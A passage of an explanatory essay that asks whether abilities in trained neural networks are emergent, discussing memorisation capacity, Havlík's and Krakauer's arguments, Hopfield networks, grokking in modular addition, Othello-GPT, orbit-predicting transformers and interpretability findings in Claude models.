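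In a 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues trained language models on data from cellular automata. Models did best on later tasks when the data came from rules like Rule 54, whose behavior is neither regular nor chaotic. Developers have also had language models invent programming problems, try to solve them, and learn from the solutions that work when run. Unlike AlphaZero, these models usually start from weights trained on human text, so it is harder to tell how much of their skill came from their own exercises.

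*Compositional Objectives* (2026) describes a follow-up by Zhang and Levin that approximates epiplexity in a form that networks can be trained to increase. But a better estimate would still not sort systems into knowledge-out and knowledge-in, because epiplexity measures how much structure a limited learner can find in its data and gives little indication of whether a complex environment or a simple rule produced that structure. Rule 54, for example, generates its data by simple interactions among identical cells, and a network can still extract a lot of structure from that data.

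### Could a network copy everything?

Krakauer and colleagues argue that the more information language contains about the world, the weaker the case for emergence in language models. Their extreme case is a system that matches every detail of its surroundings and needs no internal model. How close a real network can come to this extreme depends on how much it can store.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network can store by training small transformers on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 equally likely options, so it carried 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. Such strings contain no regularities, so a network can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the number of strings grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A network with 6.86 million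 weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion weights whose developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits.

A good language model still needs roughly two bits to specify each token of ordinary text, given the text before it. The training text therefore carries about

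15 × 10¹² × 2 = 3 × 10¹³ bits,

a thousand times more than the network can hold.

The figure of 3.6 bits per weight comes from networks with at most 20 million weights, so applying it to 8 billion is a large extrapolation. Other measurements are lower. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for another family of transformers. These figures measure what training achieved, and a better training method might store more. But a 16-bit weight can't store more than 16 bits. Even at that limit, the network could hold only 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits, less than 0.5% of the text, so it can't have copied all of the text, let alone the world the text describes.

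The calculation is consistent with Krakauer and colleagues' limit for a network that keeps growing while its surroundings stay the same. At 3.6 bits per weight, about 8 trillion weights would be enough to store all 15 trillion tokens. A network can store every token only if there are fewer than about 1.8 tokens per weight, and the network with 8 billion weights had nearly 1,900.

Adding data to a network of fixed size has the opposite effect. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on deduplicated web text, the networks memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and only then began to get better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a network that can no longer store every passage separately has to use the same weights for what many passages have in common. With enough data, the networks could complete passages from their training text about as often as passages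 they had never seen, which suggests they were not reciting the training passages from memory.

Real text collections repeat famous passages many times, and a network may well store some of those word for word. The network with 8 billion weights has ample capacity for this. If it used all its capacity for copying, it could hold about 14 billion tokens, or roughly 140,000 books of 100,000 tokens each.

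The network must also leave out most of the regularities in its training text. Finzi and colleagues derive a formula from published measurements of language models. By this formula, 15 trillion tokens contain about 6 × 10¹¹ bits of structure that could be learned with unlimited computing power, about twenty times the network's estimated capacity. The formula relies on their less rigorous method, but even if the result is ten times too high, the structure would still be twice that capacity.

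A network can compress its training text a thousandfold and still be a poor theory of it. Suppose it stored only how often each of 50,000 tokens follows each of the others. At 11 bits per pair, a table of all 2.5 billion pairs would fit into the 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits. The table would record that "of" often comes before "the", but it could not be used to keep track of the subject of a sentence. The gas law also discards almost everything about the molecules, but it keeps the three quantities that determine the pressure.

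## Whether trained neural networks are knowledge-in systems

A network that can store only a thousandth of its training text still depends on that text for most of what it can do, so Krakauer and colleagues describe language models as "clearly" knowledge-in systems. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík disagrees with their emphasis. He treats networks as large collections of simple interacting units whose abilities emerge in the same way as the collective properties that physicists and chemists study.

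### The argument for knowledge-in

Krakauer and colleagues give their reasons at several points in their paper. Put together, the argument has three premises:

- Training adjusts every weight individually, whereas a physicist deals with huge numbers of identical or nearly identical parts.
- The weights get their values from a vast body of text that people wrote, which was full of knowledge before training began.
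- Training aims at the behaviour that the finished network shows.

Krakauer and colleagues conclude that language models are knowledge-in systems. More tentatively, they suggest that training may have "programmed" the models' skills, in which case people would hardly call those skills emergent. Neural networks can approximate practically any function, and arithmetic is a function, so perhaps training on language writes arithmetic into the weights. Language might do this because it is a compressed description of the world, because it mirrors an inner language of thought, or because it works as a programming language. They say there is no definitive evidence for any of these three ideas.

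Knowing where a network's weights came from is nearly enough to establish that it is a knowledge-in system, but whether its skills are "programmed" depends on what training aimed at and what formed inside the network.

### Weights set one by one

Training calculates a separate adjustment for each weight, but nobody decides what a particular weight is for. Training uses the same rule for all the weights, and the adjustment to one depends on the current values of the others.

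The training text doesn't fully determine the individual weights either. If two units in a layer trade places and keep all their connections, every output stays the same. A layer of ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and all of the resulting networks compute the same thing. The random starting weights, not the text, determine which order training produces. Havlík cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could have the same effect as drawing all the starting weights afresh. Even so, developers who train a network twice on the same text normally expect similar abilities both times, so the abilities are evidently more stable than the weights.

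So the premise is true, and it rules out a close comparison with a crystal. Randomly shuffling all the weights of a trained network would make its output nonsense, whereas exchanging two silicon atoms in quartz changes nothing. But the premise doesn't show that each weight holds its own piece of knowledge.

### The human record

The premise about the text is the strongest of the three, because a network of the same design would acquire quite different skills if it were trained on records of chess games or weather measurements.

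It also gives Krakauer and colleagues a good reply to the popular comparison between language models and physical phase transitions. McKenzie writes that the arrival of ChatGPT made it seem as if the field had undergone a phase transition. He considers this more than a metaphor, and thinks a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues on abilities that appear only in larger models made the idea rigorous. Krakauer and colleagues object that the control parameter in a physical transition is usually a single number, such as temperature, while the "scale" of a language model stands for an enormous amount of interdependent text, the interdependent weights, or both. Cooling a magnet by one degree supplies no information about which way any arrow should point, but when a million pages are added to the training text, a new skill may simply reflect something on those pages.

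### What training aims at

The term "target" is harder to apply. Next-token prediction rewards correct addition wherever the text contains sums, but it also rewards thousands of other regularities, such as spelling and rhyme. Very few skills could be untargeted if all of these regularities count as targets, and almost no skill is a target if only next-token prediction counts. Biologists face a similar choice about whether eyes are a target of natural selection, which favours them only because they help organisms reproduce.

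Later training often has narrower aims. Instruction tuning rewards particular kinds of answer, and Krakauer and colleagues complain about "endless benchmark targeting", the practice of training models to do well on standard tests. "Programmed" is a fairer description of skills acquired this way.

"Programmed" is a weaker description of skills that come from text prediction alone. Neural networks can approximate any function, but this means only that some setting of the weights would approximate a given function. It doesn't guarantee that training will find that setting, or that the trained network will work like a written program rather than a table of answers. Krakauer and colleagues say only that the models have "perhaps" been programmed, and the argument doesn't support a stronger claim.

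### Engineering by specification and engineering by training

Programmers and developers who train neural networks are both engineers, but only the programmer specifies the exact rule. To make a machine convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, a programmer who knows the rule writes F = 1.8C + 32. A developer can instead write F = wC + b, give w and b arbitrary starting values, and supply examples such as 20°C = 68°F. With w = 1 and b = 0, the machine outputs 20, which is 48 too low, so training raises both w and b. After enough examples, they settle near 1.8 and 32 without the developer entering either value.

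A programmer specifies a procedure, whereas the developer of a neural network specifies a form for the answer, some examples and a measure of error, and leaves the procedure to training. Anyone can read the learned rule from a network with two weights, but nobody can simply read it from one with billions. This is what people mean when they say that AI systems are grown.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a comparison he credited to his co-founder Chris Olah. People set only the general conditions, as they do for a plant or a bacterial colony. A delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed that feature, but when a generative AI system summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called the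 second chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "Grown, Not Crafted". In *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, they accept that AIs are code running on computers but contrast them with traditional handcrafted software.

This is a good argument against the word "programmed", but it doesn't show that networks are knowledge-out systems. Plants and bacteria are themselves knowledge-in systems, since a seed contains a genome that evolution shaped. The comparison also understates how closely training controls a network. Training repeatedly corrects every weight, whereas a gardener waters the whole plant and doesn't correct each cell when a leaf comes out the wrong shape.

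### Behaviours that people discover

*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) argues that people discover the emergent behaviours of language models rather than design them. Its main example is copying, which a model needs in order to summarise an article containing an unfamiliar name. In 2017 See and colleagues gave a network a special mechanism for copying words from its input. The transformer, introduced the same year, has no such mechanism. Its designers let every position in a text draw on every earlier position, largely to make training efficient on parallel hardware. Transformers trained on text learned to copy anyway. Researchers noticed this and later found parts of the network that do the copying, and then related parts that continue more abstract patterns.

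Networks can also fail to work as designed. Several built to use long passages of text often ignored the distant parts, while BERT, an early transformer, could answer many factual queries without any training for that task. Holtzman and colleagues also mention that users of GPT-2, a 2019 model, could get a summary by typing "TL;DR" after an article. They doubt that any standard test would have revealed this, because someone had to think of trying it.

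These cases show that developers often do not know what they have made, but are weaker evidence about where a behaviour came from. People on the internet write "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) before a summary, so users discovered a habit that the model had learned from its training text. Ordinary programs also contain surprises, including bugs that nobody finds for years, so a behaviour can be knowledge-in even if someone had to discover it.

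Learning to copy depends on both the training text and the network's design. Ordinary writing repeats names, so copying helps with prediction, and the transformer's layout makes copying easy to learn.

### Havlík's case for emergence

Havlík starts from the simplicity of the network's units, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in a similar form in 1943. A trained network can recognise a cat, even in pictures it was not trained on, and this ability belongs to the network as a whole, not to any one unit or layer.

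Each unit has to apply a nonlinear function, one whose output is not simply proportional to its input. A stack of linear layers can do no more than a single layer. For example, if one layer doubles a number and the next triples it, one layer that multiplies by six gives the same result. Nonlinear layers cannot be merged this way, and later layers can build on what earlier ones detect. In images, for instance, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to whole objects. Nonlinearity also makes training extremely sensitive to small changes, as in Summers and Dinneen's experiment. Havlík compares this sensitivity to that of the weather.

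Havlík then argues that nobody can work out a network's abilities from what each neuron does, or the reverse. The same is true of the training data and the abilities. He suggests that networks are therefore weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, meaning that their abilities can be derived only by simulation. He prefers the word "realisation" to "simulation", because finding out what a network will learn requires training it. He says people have achieved "creation without understanding", but admits that the phrase exaggerates, since they built the networks on purpose.

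Havlík regards sudden jumps in test scores and a lack of explicit training as features that accompany emergence. He wants to define emergence instead by how information changes inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues also insist on looking inside the network, but they require a shorter description of it that still predicts its behavior. Havlík thinks it is enough that the abilities arise from the interaction of simple parts and that nobody can deduce them.

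That makes Havlík's standard too easy to meet. The transformers that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings meet it, because they consist of the same nonlinear units, no single unit holds a string, and nobody could read the strings off the weights without running the network. Their ability to reproduce the strings would therefore count as emergent, even though they only stored the strings, which had no organisation to find.

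Havlík's comparison with physics is also limited, because he describes complex structures as made of "many identical constituents", which is true of a network's units but not of its connections. Two ratios determine the behaviour of an Ising magnet of any size, while a large language model's behaviour depends on billions of separate weights. It also isn't certain that the abilities are underivable, since a theory of training might come late, as the explanation of superconductivity did. Havlík would answer that even thermodynamics doesn't follow from the behaviour of molecules without help from experiments and approximations. If so, his idea of emergence is broader than Bedau's, which excludes the gas law.

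### A magnet with memories

Havlík finds an early version of his view in Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025), Hopfield began in solid state physics and realised that he could use the physics of magnetic materials to model a network. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. His network is small enough that a reader can check by hand which of its properties somebody put in.

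Each unit has the value s = +1 or s = −1, like an arrow in a magnet. (Hopfield mostly used 0 and 1, and mentioned this version as an alternative that stores more.) The energy is

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of units. This is the energy of the Ising model without an external field, except that each pair has its own coupling. The couplings come from the patterns that the network is to remember:

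Jᵢⱼ = the sum of sᵢsⱼ over all stored patterns.

As Europhysics News describes it, storing a pattern strengthens the coupling between two units if they have the same sign in that pattern. To recall a memory, the network updates its units one at a time in random order. Each unit adds up the values of the others, multiplied by the couplings, and takes the sign of the total. No update can raise the energy, so the network eventually reaches a state that no longer changes.

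Suppose the network stores the single pattern (+,+,−,−). Units 1 and 2 agree, as do units 3 and 4, so J₁₂ = J₃₄ = 1. The other four pairs disagree, so their couplings are −1. Each of the six pairs contributes −1 to the energy of the stored pattern, so E = −6.

Suppose that some accident flips unit 1, leaving (−,+,−,−). The energy rises to 0. When unit 1 updates, its total is

J₁₂s₂ + J₁₃s₃ + J₁₄s₄ = (1)(1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3.

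This is positive, so unit 1 returns to + and the memory is restored. Units 2, 3 and 4 keep their values if they update before unit 1, because their totals are 1, −1 and −1, which match the values they already have.

The same calculation covers all 16 possible states of the network.

| Units that differ from the stored pattern | Number of such states | Energy | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 | (+,+,−,−) |
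| 1 | 4 | 0 | (+,+,−,−) |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | Either one, with equal chances |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | (−,−,+,+) |
| 4 | 1 | −6 | (−,−,+,+) |

The reversed pattern (−,−,+,+) is as stable as the original, although nobody stored it. The energy depends only on products of pairs of unit values, and reversing every unit leaves each product unchanged. In effect, the couplings record which pairs of units agree, and the same pairs agree in a pattern and its reverse.

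Nobody stored the corrections either. With one stored pattern, the total at each unit points towards the stored value whenever most of the other units are right. A network of 100 units can have exactly ten units wrong in about 17 trillion ways, and its 4,950 couplings are enough to correct all of them.

Storing several memories in one network creates additional stable states. Hopfield stored five random patterns in 30 units, which with their reversals should give ten stable states. About 85% of runs from random starting points ended in assigned memories, 5% ended very close to one, and 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". One such state mixes three stored patterns by giving each unit the value it has in at least two of them. In a large network, this mixture resembles all three patterns equally, so each has equal influence on every unit. The mixture is stable because every unit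 already has the value that most of the three patterns favor.

Many details of the couplings matter little. When Hopfield replaced each coupling in a network of 100 units with +1 or −1, keeping only its sign, storing nine memories produced about as many errors as storing twelve had with the original couplings. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* calls associative memory an emergent large-scale phenomenon that is robust against small-scale details. This robustness resembles that of a magnet near its critical point, but Europhysics News describes the same network as the result of designing an energy landscape.

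### Classifying properties instead of systems

Both descriptions of Hopfield's network are right, because they refer to different properties. This suggests applying the labels "knowledge-in" and "knowledge-out" to one property at a time, though neither Krakauer and colleagues nor Havlík proposes this.

A simple test is to change the system's input and see whether the property changes too. Storing (+,−,+,−) in the four-unit network instead changes the memory, so the memory's content is knowledge-in. The reversed state is stable whatever pattern is stored. Its stability follows from the form of the energy, so it is knowledge-out. Error correction falls between the two. It works for any single pattern, but for several patterns it works only if they are few and sufficiently different. When Hopfield stored eight patterns in 100 units and made two of them differ in only ten places, those two often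 merged into one.

A property can be knowledge-out in this sense and still be wanted. Hopfield set out to find a memory that could cope with errors, so error correction was a target, unlike the meaningless stable states. He achieved error correction by choosing a general rule, and he didn't have to supply the corrections.

Holtzman and colleagues sort the behaviours of language models in a somewhat similar way, by comparing a model's output with its training data. Some behaviours occur in both, such as summarising after "TL;DR". Others seem to have no direct source in the data, as when large translation models return an empty translation. A behaviour in the data may also lead to a different one in the model, or not appear in the model at all. In 2023, for example, models still had trouble keeping very long stories consistent, although human authors manage it.

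The test is harder to apply to a language model than to four units. Training the same design on Chinese instead of English would change which words follow one another, but the model would presumably still copy unfamiliar names, because writers in both languages repeat them. Copying would then depend on this shared repetition rather than on the language. It would not help a network trained on text that never repeated anything. The test's result therefore depends on which alternative training texts someone compares, and most laboratories cannot afford to retrain a large model to find out.

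Krakauer and colleagues could reply, as they would for Turing patterns, that the parts evolved, so even error correction in a brain is knowledge-in. But the label is more useful if it separates what an animal remembers from how its memory corrects errors. They could more easily accept the proposal as a refinement, since they already ask researchers to distinguish the local mechanisms from "the global property of interest".

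Havlík would probably object to dividing the properties at all. He regards inputs as an integral part of a network, and he could say that the stored memory is as collective as the error correction because no single coupling contains it. That is true, but in the four-unit network a few lines of arithmetic are enough to derive both from the couplings. If emergence requires that no such derivation exists, neither is emergent. Both are emergent if many simple parts only have to produce something together, but the question remains which of the two came from the stored pattern.

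## What counts as evidence of emergence in a trained network

Nobody can check a network with billions of weights by hand, the way a reader can check Hopfield's four-unit network. For networks of that size, Krakauer and colleagues conclude from their distinction that impressive behaviour is not enough to show emergence, and that researchers must also find a new coarse-graining inside the system that accounts for the behaviour.

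Physicists can often identify emergence from a system's outward behaviour. If a magnet loses its magnetisation at a certain temperature, its collective organisation must have changed, because identical atoms that follow one short rule cannot store ready-made responses. A trained network can store many of them, so its outward behaviour is weaker evidence of emergence.

### Five conditions and three tests

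According to Krakauer and colleagues, the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

- Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- Criticality: a rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, leads to an organisation that has a description of its own.
- Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
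- Novel bases: the system develops an internal "alphabet", a small set of elements that it combines to encode regularities.
- Generalisation: abilities acquired on one task also solve different tasks.

Most of these conditions concern the inside of a system. A jump in a test score, for example, does not meet the condition of criticality unless a new internal organisation appears with it. Generalisation is easier to observe from outside, but researchers usually don't know what a language model's training text contained, so a task that looks new may resemble thousands of examples in that text.

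Berti and colleagues turn the rule into three questions about any ability. Does a low-dimensional circuit, meaning a mechanism that a few numbers can describe, track the ability? Does intervening on the circuit change the behaviour? Does the circuit screen off the weights, so that once the circuit's state is known, the weights add nothing to a prediction of the behaviour?

Researchers usually start with the activations, the numbers a network's units produce while it processes an input. They fit a probe, a simple formula that estimates some quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations to change the quantity and check whether the output changes to match. Screening off is harder to establish because they have to hold the quantity fixed while changing everything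 else.

### Sudden scores

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger language models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A much-quoted example is three-digit addition, which Berti and colleagues take from Ganguli and colleagues. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

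Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps come from the scoring, which gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets a four-digit answer entirely right with probability q⁴. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to q of about 32%, 53% and 95%. The first doubling in size adds about 20 percentage points to q, and the remaining 40 or so take almost four more doublings, so accuracy on individual digits rises without a sudden jump.

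Berti and colleagues are not convinced by Schaeffer and colleagues, who scored answers by how many tokens must be changed to correct them. Under this measure, if the right answer is 9724, an answer of 2724 counts as one small error, although it is off by 7,000. On some tasks, including French-to-English translation, scores also jump under measures that give partial credit.

Du and colleagues looked at training loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them repeatedly during training. On several benchmarks, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then rose quickly, and models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size. The jumps also appeared under two smoother measures of performance. If this held in general, a model's size would not help predict its performance once its loss was known.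 Berti and colleagues report a counterexample from Elhady and colleagues, who gave one model further training in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, with or without some English mixed in. The versions trained with and without English predicted text in the new language almost equally well, but their scores on other tests differed by up to seven points.

To examine the role of chance, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each of several sizes, changing only the random seed. Near the size at which an ability appears, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successes rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trains one network per size could therefore see either a sharp jump or a gentle slope, depending on the seeds. Averaging over many models should hide such jumps. Consistent with this, Sun and Wang (2025)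 compared thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

This evidence suggests that some jumps are real for individual networks and others result from the scoring method. Neither conclusion establishes whether a network adds numbers by a general procedure.

### Why scale is not like temperature

The scale of a language model is a poor counterpart to temperature, because changing it usually also changes what the model has had the chance to learn. Krakauer and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether language models' abilities have distinct phases, as water does.

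Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025) that comes closer to the physical case. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and varied the share of biographies. Below a critical share, a model memorised almost none of the facts, even after each had appeared thousands of times. The transition was also visible in the loss, a continuous measure. Gu and colleagues attribute it to the network's limited capacity, which training allocates where it reduces the loss most. A rare set of facts therefore isn't stored until the network is large enough or the facts are common enough.

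This transition depends on a single adjustable number, much like temperature, but beyond the threshold the model memorises facts about fictional people. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for simple reasoning tasks, such as calculating the slope of a line, where the models did generalise. A sharp threshold can therefore mark the start of either memorisation or generalisation.

Double descent, another effect of increasing size, is also poor evidence of emergence. As a network grows, its error on new data often falls, then rises, then falls again. Some researchers have taken this pattern as a sign of reorganisation, but Krakauer and colleagues point out that ordinary linear regression shows the same pattern.

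The calculation is short for regression. Take 100 noisy measurements and fit them with p adjustable coefficients, one for each input, where the inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the noise adds on average

σ²p/(99 − p) when p is below 99, and 100σ²/(p − 101) when p is above 101

to the squared error on new data. The second expression assumes that, among all the coefficients that fit the measurements exactly, the method chooses the smallest.

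| Number of coefficients | Error added by noise, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

The total error changes without any reorganisation within the regression. It first falls because the early coefficients capture real regularities in the data. With about 100 coefficients, there is essentially only one way to fit every measurement, and it requires huge coefficients that follow the noise. With 1,000, there are many ways, and the one with the smallest coefficients does little harm.

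### A network that adds by rotation

The clearest case of an internal coarse-graining comes from a small network. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

Such networks often show grokking, a delayed form of generalisation that Power and colleagues described in 2022. The network soon gets every training sum right but does badly on the rest, then much later in training gets nearly all of those right too. It cannot be answering thousands of unseen sums just by recalling the training sums, because even swapping the two numbers in each would supply only about three in ten of the missing answers. But the test scores do not show what procedure it uses instead.

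Nanda and colleagues found it in the weights. The network represents each number a as an angle, wa, by means of its cosine and sine. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The network then combines the two inputs by a rule from school trigonometry,

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

with a similar rule for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

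cos w(a + b − c),

which is largest when c is the right answer.

With one value of k, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1, so a little noise could reverse their ranking. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 for k = 14 but −0.99 for k = 35. If all five values count equally, that answer's total score is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

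This formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Performance fell when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, but removing any frequency outside the five did no harm. So the five angles exist, affect the answer and come close to screening off the weights, since one can predict the answers from the formula without knowing the weights.

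The network had memorised the training sums after roughly 1,400 passes through them. The trigonometric circuit then grew gradually until about pass 9,400, while performance on unseen sums remained poor. Performance improved suddenly when weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. Berti and colleagues cite work by Abramov and colleagues that produced grokking beyond toy arithmetic, on questions that require combining several real-world facts.

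### A board inside a game model

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any opposing discs trapped between their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

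Li and colleagues fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty from the activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. They then altered the activations so that a chosen disc changed colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. Nanda and colleagues later showed that a simpler probe was enough if it classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's.

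Krakauer and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that this internal board is responsible for the legal moves. That seems too harsh, because altering the board changes the predicted moves, which is direct evidence of a causal role. Their other doubt is more serious. A 2024 analysis found that the network maintains its board with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each cover particular squares in particular situations.

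A compact variable can have a complicated mechanism behind it. Temperature, for example, is a single value, although a vast number of molecular collisions keeps it steady. If a network tracks the board with many narrow rules, that is mainly a reason to doubt how well it generalises, because a gap in the rules could make its internal board wrong in an unusual game.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of generalisation. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly trained networks on a small number of labelled games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer with earlier training on Othello scored 0.703, and one with no earlier training scored 0.708. Earlier training helped several other kinds of network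 on this measure, but all of them performed worse on Othello than on a simpler task of moving along a line.

When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, its boards were often wrong but still allowed the right set of moves. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the legal next moves. This is also a coarse-graining, since many boards share the same legal moves. It is sufficient for the next move, but it cannot serve as an effective theory of the whole game, because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves a turn later.

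### A network that predicts planets

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one group of solar systems, the program found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Each of the other groups gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. When they repeated the procedure with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities,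 they recovered the correct law every time. The result strongly supports the rule of Krakauer and colleagues, because the first model's predictions were nearly perfect but the expected theory was missing.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to the network's design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It had to learn this from data, and learned it only roughly. A circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds in its internal map. Without a good map, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

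Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Johannes Kepler had done. With a very short one, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. The reason lies in the equation of motion. Over a short interval Δt,

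next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Two positions are therefore enough for a network that computes the acceleration, while a network with a long history can simply continue the curve.

Kepler's ellipse is also an effective theory. Three numbers give its size, shape and direction, and one more gives the planet's place on it. Failing to find Newton's law inside a network therefore shows only that the network lacks that particular coarse-graining. For the network of Vafa and colleagues, however, nobody has yet proposed a better candidate, and the varying formulas suggest a collection of local rules.

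### Changes inside a network during training

Some researchers have observed a change in performance and a change inside the network at about the same time. Angelica Chen and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT and tracked their attention heads, the components that control how much each word draws on the others, during training. Over a short period, some heads began to link words by grammatical relation, such as a verb to its object, and the loss dropped steeply. Scores on grammar tests rose soon afterwards.

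Chen and colleagues then penalised heads during training for following grammatical relations, and the network failed to develop normal grammatical ability. When they applied the penalty only briefly, at the start of training, the final network was better than usual, which suggests that these heads compete with other useful structures. The intervention shows that a network needs the heads to learn grammar in the usual way, but not that the heads screen off the weights in a finished network.

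Krakauer and colleagues are more impressed by then-unpublished work by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard on an image-recognition network. The peak of double descent coincided with a change in the spectrum of the network's weights. This spectrum ranks independent patterns in the weights by how much variation each accounts for. Before the change, the contributions shrank exponentially down the ranking, so only a limited number of patterns mattered. Afterwards, the contributions followed a power law, with no natural cut-off. Krakauer and colleagues count this as an emergent capability because the network's internal structure changed as its performance improved.

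That verdict is generous by their own standard. A change in the spectrum is evidence of reorganisation, but it does not identify a variable that one could alter or use to predict the network's answers. A power law can also have more than one source, since both designed and random forests produce one.

### Line breaks in a commercial model

Researchers have recently found low-dimensional variables in large commercial models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. This task is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model receives a series of token numbers rather than an image of the page.

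In the procedure they found, the model predicts a line break if the number of characters so far in the line plus the length of the next word is more than the line width. In one example, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The word "tin" and the space before it bring the total to 46, so the word fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line.

To find the character count in the model's activations, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A straight line would put the counts too close together, and a separate dimension for each count would use far more capacity than the task needs.

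Removing these dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the internal count of 42 with other values, and the prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Changing six dimensions was enough, although the model's activations have far more.

The three quantities form a small effective theory of line breaking that, like the gas law, holds only within limits. The internal count is slightly imprecise, with a typical error of about five characters when researchers read it with probes. Certain character sequences also disrupt the counting, so the theory works for ordinary text but not for every input.

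### The words a model is ready to use

In July 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in its vocabulary, they found the direction in the activations that, averaged over a thousand texts, most directly makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The paper calls the activations built from such small sets of directions the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10% of the total variation in the activations.

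Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between a plan a person is aware of and the constant adjustments they make to stay upright without noticing. The comparison is about how information becomes available for use, and the paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active. When they swapped it for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They also split the representations of many concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 6–7% of the variation. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

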